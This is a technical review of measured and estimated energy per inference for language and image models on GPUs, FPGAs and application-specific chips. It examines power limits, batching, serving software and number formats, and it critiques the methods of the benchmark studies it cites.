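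Comparisons between the H100 and H200 depend on the power limit. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) ran Llama 3 8B on both and on AMD's MI300X, with the largest batch that was stable on each:

| Tokens per second per GPU | 300 W limit | 400 W limit | 700 W limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,473 | 1,833 | 2,191 |
| H200 | 1,255 | 1,804 | 2,418 |
| MI300X | not enforced | 1,400 | 1,824 |

Assuming each card drew its full power limit, the H200 used 17% more energy per token than the H100 at a limit of 300 watts and 9% less at 700 watts. At a limit of 400 watts, the MI300X used 31% more than the H100.

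*AI Application Benchmarking* attributes the AMD result partly to immature software. The MI300X's specifications match or beat those of both Nvidia chips in several respects, so the result reflects both the chip and the software available at the time, and later software could change it. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) benchmarks Nvidia and AMD chips, including AMD's newer MI355X. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the benchmark, explains on its page *Energy per token* that it withholds measured energy when a chip's readings are invalid or it is unclear what they cover.

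Nvidia claims that its next-generation Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack, a Blackwell system. The company made the measurements itself and chose a speed of 160 tokens per second for each user, eight times as fast as the tightest limit in Chung and colleagues' comparison. The GB300 rack can probably serve only small batches at that speed, so the gain at ordinary speeds is likely to be much smaller.

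### Serving software

Niu and colleagues ran the same models on four serving programs. vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM used 25 to 40% less energy per token than Transformers, a general-purpose library that researchers often use for its convenience.

Settings within one program also affect energy use. Zine and colleagues compared three versions of the code that relates tokens to each other in vLLM, and switched two other vLLM features on and off. Median energy differed by up to 38.8% between settings. FlashInfer, one of the three versions, often used the least energy, but no combination of settings was best for every model and task. Some settings also changed accuracy, though they were not supposed to. On a test with long documents, Qwen 3 4B scored between 0.37 and 0.43 with FlashInfer and between 0.20 and 0.35 with the other two versions. Energy savings from software settings therefore need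 to be checked for accuracy, just as savings from 8-bit numbers do.

Prefix caching, one of the features that Zine and colleagues tested, stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. This saves energy in a service whose prompts share long openings, but it makes a benchmark that sends the same prompt repeatedly understate the energy that new prompts use. Ma and colleagues found that repeated prompts appeared to use less than 0.5 millijoules per input token, whereas new prompts used 10 to 14 on the models they compared.

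These effects multiply. In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights used 0.12 watt-hours of GPU energy per request with 32-bit numbers and no batching. With 16-bit numbers, a dedicated serving program and requests arriving at regular intervals, it used 0.0011 watt-hours, about 1/110 as much.

### Clocks and power limits

Chung and colleagues did not vary the GPU's clock speed or power limit. *GreenLLM* (2025) measured a model with 14 billion weights on an A100 and found that energy use was lowest at intermediate clock speeds, both for reading prompts and for generating text. Higher voltage increases energy use at high speeds, and static power increases it at low speeds.

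A power limit has a similar effect when the chip is busy enough to reach it. In *AI Application Benchmarking*, the H100 ran Llama 3 8B most efficiently with a 300-watt limit, less than half its 700-watt rating. It kept two-thirds of its speed and, if it drew the full limit at both settings, used 36% less energy per token. This calculation allows only 25 watts per GPU for the rest of the server. With about 260 watts per GPU, as in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, and the same speeds, the best limit would be 400 watts, because a slower GPU keeps the rest of the server running longer.

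Many jobs never reach their GPU's power limit. Ma and colleagues ran models with about 4 billion weights on an H200 and set power limits from 280 to 700 watts. For single requests and short batched answers, the chip drew at most 292 watts, and changing the limit altered throughput by less than 3%. Lowering the clock speed directly saved 20 to 32% of the energy used to generate answers of up to about 4,000 tokens, usually with little loss of speed. But their software left the GPU idle between operations more than half the time, so individual operations could run slower without delaying the output much. A server that keeps its GPU busier would probably save less.

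Setting a GPU's power limit too low can slow inference and increase energy per token. For maths problems handled one at a time, *Where Does the Energy Go?* found no loss of speed at 400 watts per GPU, but at 300 watts the server ran at a third of its speed and used 2.5 times as much energy per token. When the server handled four requests a second, the 300-watt limit appeared to save 4% compared with 400 watts, but that saving is doubtful because the same load had used slightly less energy per token in the main test.

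### What a published figure must state

A reader can't interpret a figure for energy per inference without the following:

- **Model and number format**, including whether reasoning was on.
- **GPU model and number of GPUs**, with the clock speed or average power during the test. The power limit alone isn't enough, because the chip may never have reached it.
- **Prompt length and output length**, and whether the figure is per output token, per token of any kind or per response.
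- **Actual batch size or request rate**, with the latency that users experienced.
- **Serving software and version**, and whether caching shortened the work.
- **System boundary**, including idle time, and whether someone measured the energy or calculated it from a power budget. SemiAnalysis, which publishes both kinds of figure, warns that they are not interchangeable.

Once the model and chip are known, batch size and output length affect a GPU's energy figure most. *Inference for Reasoning Models* varied only the batch size on one H100, and energy per token changed by a factor of more than 40. The difference between the H100 and the newer B200 is smaller, with a median of 35%.

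The figure of 0.151 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B is reported with nearly every detail on the list: 16-bit numbers, one B200, chat answers averaging 627 tokens, batches of up to 512, vLLM 0.11.1, and GPU energy measured with a full batch. The main omission is clock speed. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that clock speed could change such a figure by between a few percent and about a third.

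## Do FPGAs use less energy per inference than GPUs?

Engineers often assume that FPGAs are more energy-efficient than GPUs, but at least one comparison used to support this is of power rather than energy. Athur, Pawar and Arora (2025), in *Out-of-the-Box Performance of FPGAs for ML Workloads Using Vitis AI*, describe the FPGA advantage as well known. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, support it by noting that an Nvidia Titan X can draw up to five times as much power as an Intel Arria 10 FPGA when running the image network AlexNet. Energy per image also depends on speed, so the Titan X would use less energy per image if it labeled more than five times as many images per second as the Arria 10.

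The measurements indicate that an FPGA can use less energy per inference than some GPUs of similar age when each handles one request at a time, but this depends on the length of the prompt and whether the comparison includes the host server's energy. For a busy language-model service, a current GPU almost certainly uses far less energy per inference than an FPGA.

### Where an FPGA saves energy

An FPGA can avoid most of the energy that an ordinary processor spends on fetching instructions, because the designer can build the order of operations into the circuit. In practice, many designs keep some instructions. *FlightLLM* (2024), an FPGA design for language models, compiles each model into a list of them. They add little energy if each one controls enough work. The FPGA design in Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cruella*, performs up to 4,096 multiplications per clock cycle, so even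 an instruction that lasted a single cycle would be shared among thousands of them. (This is a different Yang from the one who tested GPU sensors.)

A designer can also connect the output of one stage directly to the input of the next, which avoids writing intermediate results to external memory and reading them back. *FlightLLM* merges the step that relates tokens to each other with the function that follows it, and matrix multiplications with the simple functions applied to their results. GPU software now does a lot of this merging too, so the FPGA's advantage from this is probably smaller than it used to be.

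The clearest advantage of FPGAs is that they can be reconfigured for new number formats. Several recent open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and China's Kimi K3, store most of their weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits for each weight plus an 8-bit scale shared by every 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight. A GPU designed before the format existed has no circuit for it and has to convert each weight to 16 bits before multiplying. Yang and colleagues configured the Alveo U55C, an AMD FPGA board from 2021, to multiply 4-bit weights by 16-bit numbers directly, with each of the chip's multipliers computing two products at once. The board then generated text 1.15 to 1.87 times as fast as it did with 16-bit weights.

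Using an FPGA without designing a circuit for it loses many of these savings. Athur and colleagues tested Vitis AI, AMD's toolkit for running neural networks on its FPGAs. The toolkit loads a ready-made processor design, which fetches instructions from external memory much as other processors do. It converted every model to 8-bit numbers and fixed the batch size at one image on a small board and three on the U55C. It could not run transformers, the type of network behind language models, on either board. The U55C stayed below 35% of its peak arithmetic rate.

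### What reconfigurability costs

Most of an FPGA's area goes to the wires and switches that make it configurable. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, modelled a design similar to a commercial FPGA and calculated that the parts that perform the logic take up only 3.4% of the area. The extra wiring and switches add capacitance to every signal's path.

To estimate this overhead, Kuon and Rose implemented each of a varied set of circuits twice, as a configuration for an Altera FPGA and as an ASIC. Both versions used 90-nanometre processes and 1.2 volts. They excluded any circuit whose two versions differed by more than 5% in register count, because the design software might then have produced two different circuits. The power figures come from design software, not from measurements of finished chips.

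Boutros and colleagues repeated the exercise for neural networks but did not compare energy. They wrote three accelerator designs, each with versions for the image networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, then moved the same nine versions from an Arria 10 FPGA to a 28-nanometre ASIC process.

| FPGA compared with ASIC | Kuon and Rose, general logic only | Kuon and Rose, with built-in multipliers and memory | Boutros and colleagues, image networks |
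|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 35 times | 18 times | 8.7 times |
| Time per calculation | 3.4 to 4.6 times | 3.0 to 4.1 times | 2.8 to 6.3 times |
| Switching power | 14 times | 7.1 times | not compared |

The middle column is the better guide to the energy penalty for neural networks. Modern FPGAs contain multipliers and memory blocks with fixed circuits, like an ASIC's, and neural networks use both heavily. At equal clock speeds, 7.1 times the switching power means 7.1 times the switching energy for the same calculation. Kuon and Rose note that their circuits were small, while an FPGA's clock wiring is sized for much larger ones, so the gap could be narrower for a design that fills the chip. They couldn't determine the gap in static power, which came out at 87 times under typical conditions and 5.4 times under worst-case conditions.

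The reported speed gap for image networks is probably too small, because the Arria 10 was made on a newer process (20 nanometres) than the ASIC. Boutros and colleagues also point out that an ASIC designed from scratch could do better than one adapted from an FPGA design.

The speed ratios in the last column assume unlimited memory bandwidth. When Boutros and colleagues instead gave both versions the same external memory, delivering 17 gigabytes per second, the ASIC's average speed advantage fell from 4.3 times to 2.0, because the ASIC spent more of its time waiting for data.

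Energy should behave similarly, since reconfigurable wiring on the processor doesn't change the energy used inside a separate memory chip. In the earlier example of an A100 running a model with 8 billion weights, suppose the arithmetic used 7.1 times as much energy and everything else stayed the same. A single request would use 674 millijoules per token instead of 607, an increase of 11%. In a batch of 64, the figure would rise from 40 millijoules to 107. These are not predictions for any real FPGA, because the factor of 7.1 comes from an old manufacturing process, but the smaller relative increase for a single request explains why FPGAs compete best with GPUs at small batch sizes.

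FPGAs also run at lower clock speeds and usually have less memory bandwidth. Yang, Kim and colleagues ran their U55C design at 185 megahertz and compared it with Nvidia's A40 GPU, which runs at 1,740 megahertz. The slower clock can add static energy to each calculation. The U55C's memory delivers 460 gigabytes per second, compared with 696 for the A40 and 2,040 for an A100.

### Early comparisons on image networks

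In *Deep-Learning Inferencing with High-Performance Hardware Accelerators*, Kljucaric and George (2019) ran two image networks on FPGAs, GPUs and ordinary processors to recognise handwritten Chinese characters in 252,545 images. They tried batch sizes from 1 to 2,048 where the hardware and software allowed, and reported each device's fastest result.

Nvidia's V100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the A100, was the most efficient device. It processed 125.9 images per second per watt with AlexNet and 47.2 with a shortened version of GoogLeNet, using 7.9 and 21 millijoules per image respectively. The most efficient FPGA was a Xilinx chip running Zebra, a commercial design from Mipsology. The V100 was 1.65 times as efficient as that chip with AlexNet and 1.84 times as efficient with GoogLeNet.

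These efficiencies are based on stated rather than measured power. Kljucaric and George used the V100's 300-watt rating and Mipsology's claim that Zebra stays below 40 watts. The V100 was 12 to 14 times as fast, so it used less energy per inference unless the FPGA drew less than about 22 to 24 watts. If the FPGA drew 65 watts, the chip's rating, the V100's efficiency advantage would grow to between 2.7 and 3 times. It would grow further if the V100 drew less than its rated power, as GPUs often do.

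The FPGA matched or beat Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs in performance per watt. Kljucaric and George attribute the difference between the GPU generations to the V100's matrix units, which the older GPUs lacked. However, the comparison put the older cards at a disadvantage, because the P100 could run GoogLeNet only at a batch size of one and the GTX 1080 Ti had to use 32-bit numbers.

The design loaded onto an FPGA mattered as much as the choice between chips. On the same Xilinx chip, Xilinx's own design was roughly a tenth as efficient as Zebra. This is a problem for compute accounting, because an inspector can't tell much about an FPGA's energy per inference from its model alone. The inspector would also need to know the configuration file, which the owner can replace at any time.

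Some comparisons that favour FPGAs use different methods for the two kinds of chip. In *Energy and Temperature Analysis of AI/Machine Learning Algorithms on Different Hardware Systems*, Karia, Isik and colleagues report the preliminary finding that FPGAs used less energy than GPUs, especially for transformers. They simulated the FPGA's power with the vendor's software but read the GPU's power from Nvidia's tool. In their direct method, they also estimate the GPU's energy from its peak power, which overstates it whenever the power varies during a run. The finding may still be right, but these methods make it weak evidence that FPGAs use less energy.

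### Language models with one request at a time

*FlightLLM* reported six times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's V100S, a faster version of the V100, at a batch size of one. Compression probably explains a good part of that, because the design removes some of a model's weights and stores the rest in fewer bits. Yang and colleagues calculate that it reads at most 2.95 gigabytes of weights per token. Before compression, a Llama model of the same size takes up 13.4 gigabytes with 16-bit weights, according to Patel and Singh, so an 8-bit version would need 6.7, more than twice what the FPGA reads. GPUs can run compressed models too, so the sixfold figure reflects the software and the compression as well as the chip.

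The test that Yang, Kim and colleagues published in November 2026 removes that difference. They ran vLLM on the A40 GPU with a routine that keeps the weights in MXFP4 until just before each multiplication, so both chips read the same number of bytes for the weights. Most of the team works at HyperAccel, a South Korean accelerator company, and so had an interest in the result, but they gave the GPU strong software.

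They tested six models with 1 billion to 20 billion weights. In each run, the chip read a prompt for one request and then generated 256 tokens, with total contexts from 512 to about 16,000 tokens. After a warm-up, they made five measured runs of each case and read the power from each card's own sensor. The results below are averages across models:

| A40 compared with the U55C | Context of 512 tokens | Context of 16K tokens |
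|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 2.7 times | 4.2 times |
| Card power | 4.7 times | about 5 times |
| Energy per token | 1.75 times | 1.18 times |

(The power ratio at 16K is calculated from the other two figures in that column.)

The GPU was faster in every case, but it used more energy in all except one because it drew much more power. The exception was the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, at the longest context, where the A40 used 8% less energy than the FPGA. The average gap of 18% at a 16K context is not much larger than the combined error that two built-in sensors could produce.

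The gap narrows at longer contexts because this FPGA design reads a request's stored keys and values repeatedly. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and the FPGA reads each set once for every head that uses it, or four times per token. At a context of 16K tokens, the stored keys and values take up 2.1 gigabytes, so the FPGA reads 8.6 gigabytes of them plus 6.7 gigabytes of weights, for a total of 15.3 gigabytes. A GPU that reads each set once reads only 8.9 gigabytes. At 512 tokens, the totals are 7.0 gigabytes for the FPGA and 6.8 for the GPU, so the repeated reading hardly matters. A different configuration might avoid it, so the narrowing is not a general property of FPGAs.

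The U55C also lost time on work that involves no weights, such as choosing each new token from the vocabulary. With a context of 512 tokens, this work took 5 to 15 milliseconds per token, or 27% to 67% of the total time. Yang and colleagues had halved the width of the unit that does it, because the full version would not fit next to the new multiplication circuits. For the models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, the U55C used only about half of its memory bandwidth, while the A40 used 70% to 76% of its own.

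The A40 GPU is made on a newer process than the U55C FPGA (8 nanometres versus 16), which should lower its energy use. But the U55C has memory stacks beside the processor, whereas the A40 uses separate graphics memory chips connected by longer wires, so the A40 should use more energy per byte transferred. A GPU with stacked memory would have been a better match.

Compression can affect energy per token as much as the choice of chip does. With Llama 3.1 8B and a context of 512 tokens, the U55C drew 67.4 watts and produced 36.8 tokens per second, or 1.83 joules per token. Yang and colleagues list another FPGA design, EdgeLLM, which uses about 1.08 joules per token for a model with 6 billion weights and reads less than half as many bytes per token as the U55C design. The gap between these two FPGA designs is about as large as the average gap between the U55C and the A40 at short contexts.

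### Counting the host server and the prompt

The figures for the U55C and A40 cover only the cards. Both need a host server, and a slower card keeps its host running longer for each token. At a context of 512, the A40 draws 4.7 times as much power and is 2.7 times as fast. If the A40 is at its limit of 300 watts, the FPGA draws 64. The two then use equal energy per token when the host adds 75 watts to each:

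- U55C: 64 + 75 = 139 watts, at a relative speed of 1
- A40: (300 + 75) / 2.7 = 139 watts for the same number of tokens

If the host draws more than 75 watts per card, the A40 uses less energy per token than the U55C. The two-GPU server in *Where Does the Energy Go?* drew about 260 watts per GPU for components other than the GPUs, and at that level the U55C would use about 1.6 times as much energy per token as the A40. At a context of 16K, the threshold falls from 75 watts to about 15. An operator could reduce the FPGA's energy per token by putting many cards in one server, or by using a board with its own small processor, which needs no host.

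The comparison also leaves out the energy used to read the prompt. Unlike a GPU, the U55C design reads the prompt one token at a time. Each prompt token takes nearly as much work as a generated one, although it skips the choice of the next token. If a prompt token uses two-thirds as much energy as a generated token on the FPGA, and reading the prompt adds almost nothing on the GPU, the A40's average disadvantage of 1.75 times disappears once the prompt is slightly longer than the answer. Coding agents read far more than they write, so this design would probably use more energy than the A40 on that work, even with one user.

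This limit also comes from the design, not from FPGAs in general. But reading many tokens together requires more arithmetic per byte fetched, and reconfigurability reduces an FPGA's efficiency most in arithmetic.

### Larger batches and newer GPUs

Batching needs spare arithmetic capacity, and the U55C design has almost none. Yang and colleagues included enough multipliers to keep up with the memory when serving one request. The design performs 4,096 multiplications per cycle at 185 megahertz, or about 1.5 trillion operations per second counting additions, and a quarter of that when both numbers have 16 bits. A second request would therefore take almost as long as the first, even if the two shared the weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that serving batches would require more multipliers or a different schedule.

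The design uses only about a quarter of the chip's multipliers, so the chip could do more arithmetic. But even the U55C's full arithmetic capacity is small for the power it draws. Athur and colleagues list a peak of 26 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a maximum power of 150 watts, or 0.17 trillion operations per second per watt. The H100's figure is eight times higher, at 1.4 trillion per watt, even though it is for 16-bit numbers. These are ratings rather than measured results, but with a gap that large, the FPGA has little chance of using less energy than the GPU when arithmetic limits the speed.

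In measurements from separate studies, the GPU also used less energy. The U55C's 1.83 joules per token is 12 times what Chung and colleagues measured on a busy B200 running Qwen 3 32B, a model four times as large. Both figures exclude the host, and the GPU was at a disadvantage because it used 16-bit weights. The models and conditions differ, but those differences could not plausibly account for a 12-fold gap.

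It is less obvious what would happen if a recent data-centre GPU served only one user. Neither the sixfold figure for the V100S nor the results for the A40 involve an H100 or anything newer. The simple model from the start gives an estimate for the A100, which dates from the same year as the A40 but has stacked memory. For Llama 3.1 8B with the same 6.73 gigabytes of weights, and assuming that the A100 reaches 70% of its rated bandwidth, the energy per token is:

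| A100, one request | Joules per token |
|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 0.71 |
| Idle power | 0.38 |
| Arithmetic and stored context | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Total | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The upper end allows for arithmetic wasted on padding. The whole range is below the U55C's 1.83 joules, so the FPGA's advantage over the A40 might not extend to an A100, even with a single user. The A100's measured energy could still be higher than the U55C's, because the estimate leaves out the work of unpacking 4-bit weights and the gaps between operations.

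### Where FPGAs have the stronger case

FPGAs make most sense when requests arrive one at a time and can't wait to be batched. A car has to process each camera frame as it arrives, so its computer can't save energy by processing many frames together. Boutros and colleagues add that FPGAs can connect directly to many kinds of sensor, which suits a network that forms part of a larger machine. Microsoft's Brainwave system used FPGAs in data centres to answer individual requests quickly.

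An FPGA can be slower than a GPU even for a single request. The A40 generated text faster than the U55C at every context length, and a person waiting for an answer would notice a 2.7-fold difference. The FPGA's advantage there was its low power, which matters if the site can't supply or cool a 300-watt card. Smaller FPGA boards use much less power, and Athur and colleagues tested one with a maximum of 15 watts, including its own processor.

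The figures most favourable to FPGAs come from small pieces of networks on embedded hardware. *Energy Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Network Inference on FPGAs and Accelerated GPUs* (Ünalacak and Singaaravadivelu, 2021), a master's thesis advised by Volvo Cars, compared individual layers on an FPGA and on an embedded GPU with added accelerator cores. The FPGA was up to 23 times as energy-efficient, and it did even better with narrow number formats that the GPU couldn't process. On a separate measure called operational energy efficiency, the GPU was up to 1.64 times better. Each figure is the best case for its side, and the thesis estimated the FPGA's power with design tools but measured the GPU's. Part of the FPGA's lead may therefore come from the GPU platform's base power, which is spread over little work when the layer is small.

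## How much energy do application-specific chips save?

Application-specific chips often use less energy than GPUs on the work they suit, but the measured savings are much smaller than commonly believed. In the best-matched test, a chip built for neural networks was 1.4 times as efficient as a GPU on large matrix multiplications and slightly less efficient on another common operation. A looser comparison across 15 language models found a median efficiency advantage of 1.8 times. Claims of tenfold or greater savings mostly come from comparisons with much older GPUs or from unmeasured power figures.

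Application-specific chips' reputation for saving energy dates from Google's first TPU, which ran inference only. In a 2017 paper, Google reported that the TPU delivered 30 to 80 times the performance per watt of the GPU and server processor then in its data centres. That GPU, Nvidia's K80, had no matrix units, whereas the TPU was built around a large grid of 8-bit multipliers. Nvidia added matrix units with the V100 and support for 8-bit formats in later generations, so a modern GPU has much of what made the first TPU efficient.

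### What each saving gives up

The TPU's grid of multipliers saves energy by reusing each number it fetches, but its size is fixed, so matrices that don't match it waste part of the grid. A 300-column matrix needs two passes through a 256-column grid, and 41% of the columns in those passes do no useful work. The savings also depend on applying each set of weights to many inputs, so much of the benefit disappears when a language model generates text for a single user.

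A chip with enough memory of its own doesn't have to fetch data from separate memory chips. According to Patel and Singh, each chip from the company Groq keeps all its data in about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory. Cerebras makes a chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. In the earlier example of an A100 running a model with 8 billion weights, reading the weights from external memory took 420 millijoules per token for a single request. At the A100's figure for its smallest local memories, the same read would take 51 millijoules. In a batch of 64, though, the requests already share each read, so the saving would be less than 6 millijoules out of 40 per token.

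On-chip memory takes up far more silicon per byte than off-chip memory, so chips that rely on it hold less data. Patel and Singh report that serving a model with 70 billion weights takes about 576 Groq chips in nine racks, while a single H200 can hold such a model if its weights are compressed.

Narrow number formats save energy on both arithmetic and data movement, but only if the model stays accurate enough. MLPerf has two versions of a test with the language model BERT, one requiring 99% of the original model's accuracy and the other 99.9%. Tschand and colleagues found that 8-bit integers were accurate enough for the first version, but the stricter one required 16-bit numbers, which roughly halved efficiency. Once hardware supported an 8-bit floating-point format, efficiency on the stricter version rose to about 85% of that on the first. An ASIC built without a suitable format can't have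 it added after manufacture.

The most extreme step is to store the weights permanently in read-only memory (ROM) on the chip when it is made. Ganti and Xu (2026), in *From LLM to Silicon*, assume that reading a bit takes 0.5 picojoules from on-chip ROM and 20 from external memory. The external-memory figure resembles the old 45-nanometre data. Replacing it with the 11.7 picojoules that other researchers use for the H100 reduces the gap from 40-fold to 23-fold, which is still large. ROM also keeps its contents without power, so the chip can switch off the parts it isn't reading. However, the owner can't change the weights, so a new model needs a new chip.

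GPU makers have adopted several of these ideas besides matrix units. Nvidia's H100 added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and its Blackwell generation added 4-bit. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's inference technology, and Groq's founder and core engineers joined Nvidia. An ASIC can still save energy by simplifying the caches, schedulers and general-purpose units around the matrix units, but the possible savings are smaller than they were for Google in 2017.

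### What the ratings suggest about current TPUs

Google's November 2026 benchmark results for Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, cover training speed and include no energy figures. Outsiders also can't compare Google's energy figure for a median Gemini prompt with a GPU's energy use, because they don't know the model or the number of tokens.

Manufacturers' ratings allow a rough comparison. The table divides the peak speeds and memory bandwidths that Patel and Singh list by each chip's rated power:

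| Chip | Type | Power (watts) | Trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt | Gigabytes per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | GPU | 700 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | GPU | 1,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | ASIC | about 500 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Google Ironwood | ASIC | about 600 | 3.8 | 12.3 |

According to their specifications, Ironwood offers 1.7 times as much arithmetic per watt as the B200 and 1.5 times as much memory bandwidth per watt. Bandwidth matters more than arithmetic for generating text in small batches. Trainium2 is close to the H100 and well behind the B200, so application-specific chips aren't always more efficient than GPUs.

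This order could easily change on real workloads. The two ASICs' power figures are approximate, and peak speeds can be as misleading as rated power. Patel and Singh cite an independent test in which AMD's MI300X GPU reached only about 620 trillion operations per second, less than half its rated 1,307 trillion.

### Qualcomm's chips and GPUs on 15 models

Researchers have measured some other ASICs directly. Sada, Tatineni and colleagues (2025), in *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters*, tested Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra, a card with four inference chips, against GPUs on 15 language models with 117 million to 90 billion weights. Their speeds and power readings give these results for six of the models:

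| Model | GPUs | GPU tokens per joule | Qualcomm tokens per joule | Qualcomm's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M | one A100 | 9.9 | 35.9 | 3.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | one A100 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 2.2 times |
| Granite 20B | one H200 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 times |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | eight A6000s | 2.7 | 16.8 | 6.3 times |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | one A100 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 1.2 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | one H200 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 0.8 times |

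Qualcomm's chips were more efficient on 12 of the 15 models. With the six models below 20 billion weights, their advantage was between 1.8 and 3.6 times. With the nine larger ones, the median was only 1.2. (Sada and colleagues report a gain of up to 26.0 tokens per second per watt. That is a difference, not a ratio, and it belongs to GPT-2.)

Sada and colleagues gave both kinds of device the same request loads, sending a fixed prompt through versions of vLLM with 32 to 256 requests outstanding at once. They don't report the batch size that each device actually ran or the number formats. The model with 90 billion weights would need 180 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but it ran on a single H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. At least one GPU run must therefore have used fewer than 16 bits per weight, and the paper doesn't give enough information to tell whether Qualcomm's chips used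 the same format.

The choice of GPUs also helped Qualcomm. For each model, Sada and colleagues compared Qualcomm's chips with the fastest GPU set-up rather than the most efficient one. For DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, the fastest was eight A6000s drawing 1,242 watts. A single A100 was 83% as fast. Even if the A100 drew 443 watts, the highest A100 reading in the comparison, Qualcomm's advantage would fall from 6.3 times to 2.7 times.

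The Granite result probably contains an error in the other direction. The paper lists two Qualcomm chips drawing 441 watts together, but in every other run each chip drew between 69 and 76 watts, so 441 watts would fit six chips. If two chips drew the usual 147 watts at the listed speed, Qualcomm would lead by a factor of 1.8 instead of losing.

Some of the speeds are also hard to believe. Qwen 2.5 32B needs about 64 billion operations per token, so the reported 6,215 tokens per second would require 398 trillion operations per second from an A100, whose 16-bit peak is 312 trillion. Either the GPU was calculating in 8 bits or the speed is wrong. The H200 also ran Llama 3.3 70B faster than Llama 3.1 8B, at 5,366 tokens per second against 3,103, although the larger model needs about nine times as much arithmetic per token. Something other than the GPU probably slowed the smaller models, where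 Qualcomm had its most consistent lead.

The power readings come from the vendors' own software and leave out the host server. Adding 260 watts per device for the host, the figure from the two-GPU server described earlier, would cut Qualcomm's advantage on Llama 3.1 8B from 2.2 times to 1.6 times. Qualcomm provided hardware and technical help for the study. The results are reasonable evidence that Qualcomm's chips can compete with GPUs on energy, but they are not reasonable evidence for any particular ratio.

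### A closer match inside one laptop

Bryngelson compared Apple's Neural Engine with the GPU in the same M5 Pro laptop, using 16-bit numbers and the same batch sizes for both.

| Work | Neural Engine | GPU | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication, billion operations per second per watt | 866 | 603 | Neural Engine, 1.4 times |
| Convolution (used in image networks), same unit | 1,372 | 1,392 | GPU, by about 5% in repeated tests |
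| Simple operations on long streams of data, gigabytes per second per watt | 2.0 | 27.1 | GPU, 14 times |

The Neural Engine saves energy by drawing little power. On matrices 4,096 numbers wide, it was 3.6 times slower than the GPU but drew 9.5 watts instead of 53.3. It does much worse than the GPU in the last row because that work involves almost no arithmetic. Bryngelson found that the engine's way of feeding data through a program limited it to about a tenth of the bandwidth the GPU reached. A program can avoid much of this loss by merging simple operations with the matrix multiplications around them.

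The engine also slows down on very large matrices. Its speed peaked at 10.2 trillion operations per second on matrices 2,048 wide and fell to 4.9 trillion at 8,192, because the data no longer fitted in its on-chip memory. Its power draw also fell by about half, so the chip's energy per operation hardly changed, but the rest of the laptop would have to stay on about twice as long for the same number of operations.

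The power estimates from Apple's software exclude external memory. In the two cases Bryngelson checked, including memory would have increased the GPU's power by a larger percentage than the engine's, so the omission probably doesn't exaggerate the engine's advantage over the GPU.

Matching the generation matters because successive generations of one type of chip can differ more in efficiency than an ASIC and a GPU do. Tschand and colleagues compared successive versions of one ASIC on BERT, with the same software and number format. The newest version was 1.72 times as fast and drew 0.38 times as much power, which makes it 4.5 times as efficient. They describe this as a fourfold gain and elsewhere give the increase in speed as around 1.5 times. MLPerf hasn't verified these results. The test didn't include a GPU, so it doesn't show how much energy an ASIC saves over one, but someone comparing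 a new ASIC with an old GPU could easily attribute a gain of this size to specialisation.

Part of such a gain comes from manufacturing. Ganti and Xu estimate that moving a design from a 6-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one doubles its efficiency, with lower voltage and lower capacitance each contributing a factor of 1.4. A GPU maker can get the same improvement by moving to the newer process.

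### The smallest chips

MLPerf Tiny tests chips that typically run on less than 50 milliwatts. Ordinary microcontrollers, signal processors and neural accelerators can all run the same models under one procedure. Power results are more common here than for data-centre chips. In the September 2025 round, 27 of the 70 results from four entrants included power measurements, according to MLCommons' *New MLPerf Tiny v1.3 Benchmark Results Released* (2025).

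MLCommons published the next round, version 1.4, on 7 July 2026. The French chip designer ASYGN (2026) reported that its ColibryNPU, a microcontroller with a neural accelerator, used 22.2 microjoules to detect whether an image contained a person. ASYGN calls this the lowest figure for that task.

The company adds that a coin cell could power the system for over three years at one inference per second. A 220 milliamp-hour cell at 3 volts holds about 2,400 joules, enough for 107 million inferences, or 3.4 years at that rate. The company's estimate therefore leaves almost no energy for the camera or standby power. If the camera and standby power together averaged another 22 microwatts, the cell would last 1.7 years.

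A chip's energy per inference depends on the voltage and clock speed at which it runs. Another entrant, Syntiant (2024), reported that its Core 2 neural processor used 43.8 microjoules to recognise a spoken keyword in a high-performance setting, at 1.1 volts and 98.7 megahertz. Each inference took 1.5 milliseconds, so the chip drew about 29 milliwatts. Syntiant also submitted results at a second setting chosen for minimum energy, so the same chip can have two valid scores for one task. Neither is comparable with ASYGN's score, which is for a different task, finding a person in an image.

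Specialised circuits seem to help at this scale. In an earlier round, Syntiant's NDP120 processor used considerably less energy than STMicroelectronics boards without an accelerator, according to *MLCommons Releases Latest MLPerf Tiny Benchmark Results for On-Device TinyML*. But lowering the voltage can also save a lot of energy. STMicroelectronics says that its STM32U3 microcontroller uses nearly six times less energy than its older STM32L4, and attributes this to running transistors close to the lowest voltage at which they switch.

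The 2025 round added a test in which chips detect a wake word in continuous audio. Syntiant (2025) reported the lowest energy per inference in that test and said that its NDP120 chip was busy only about 2% of the time.

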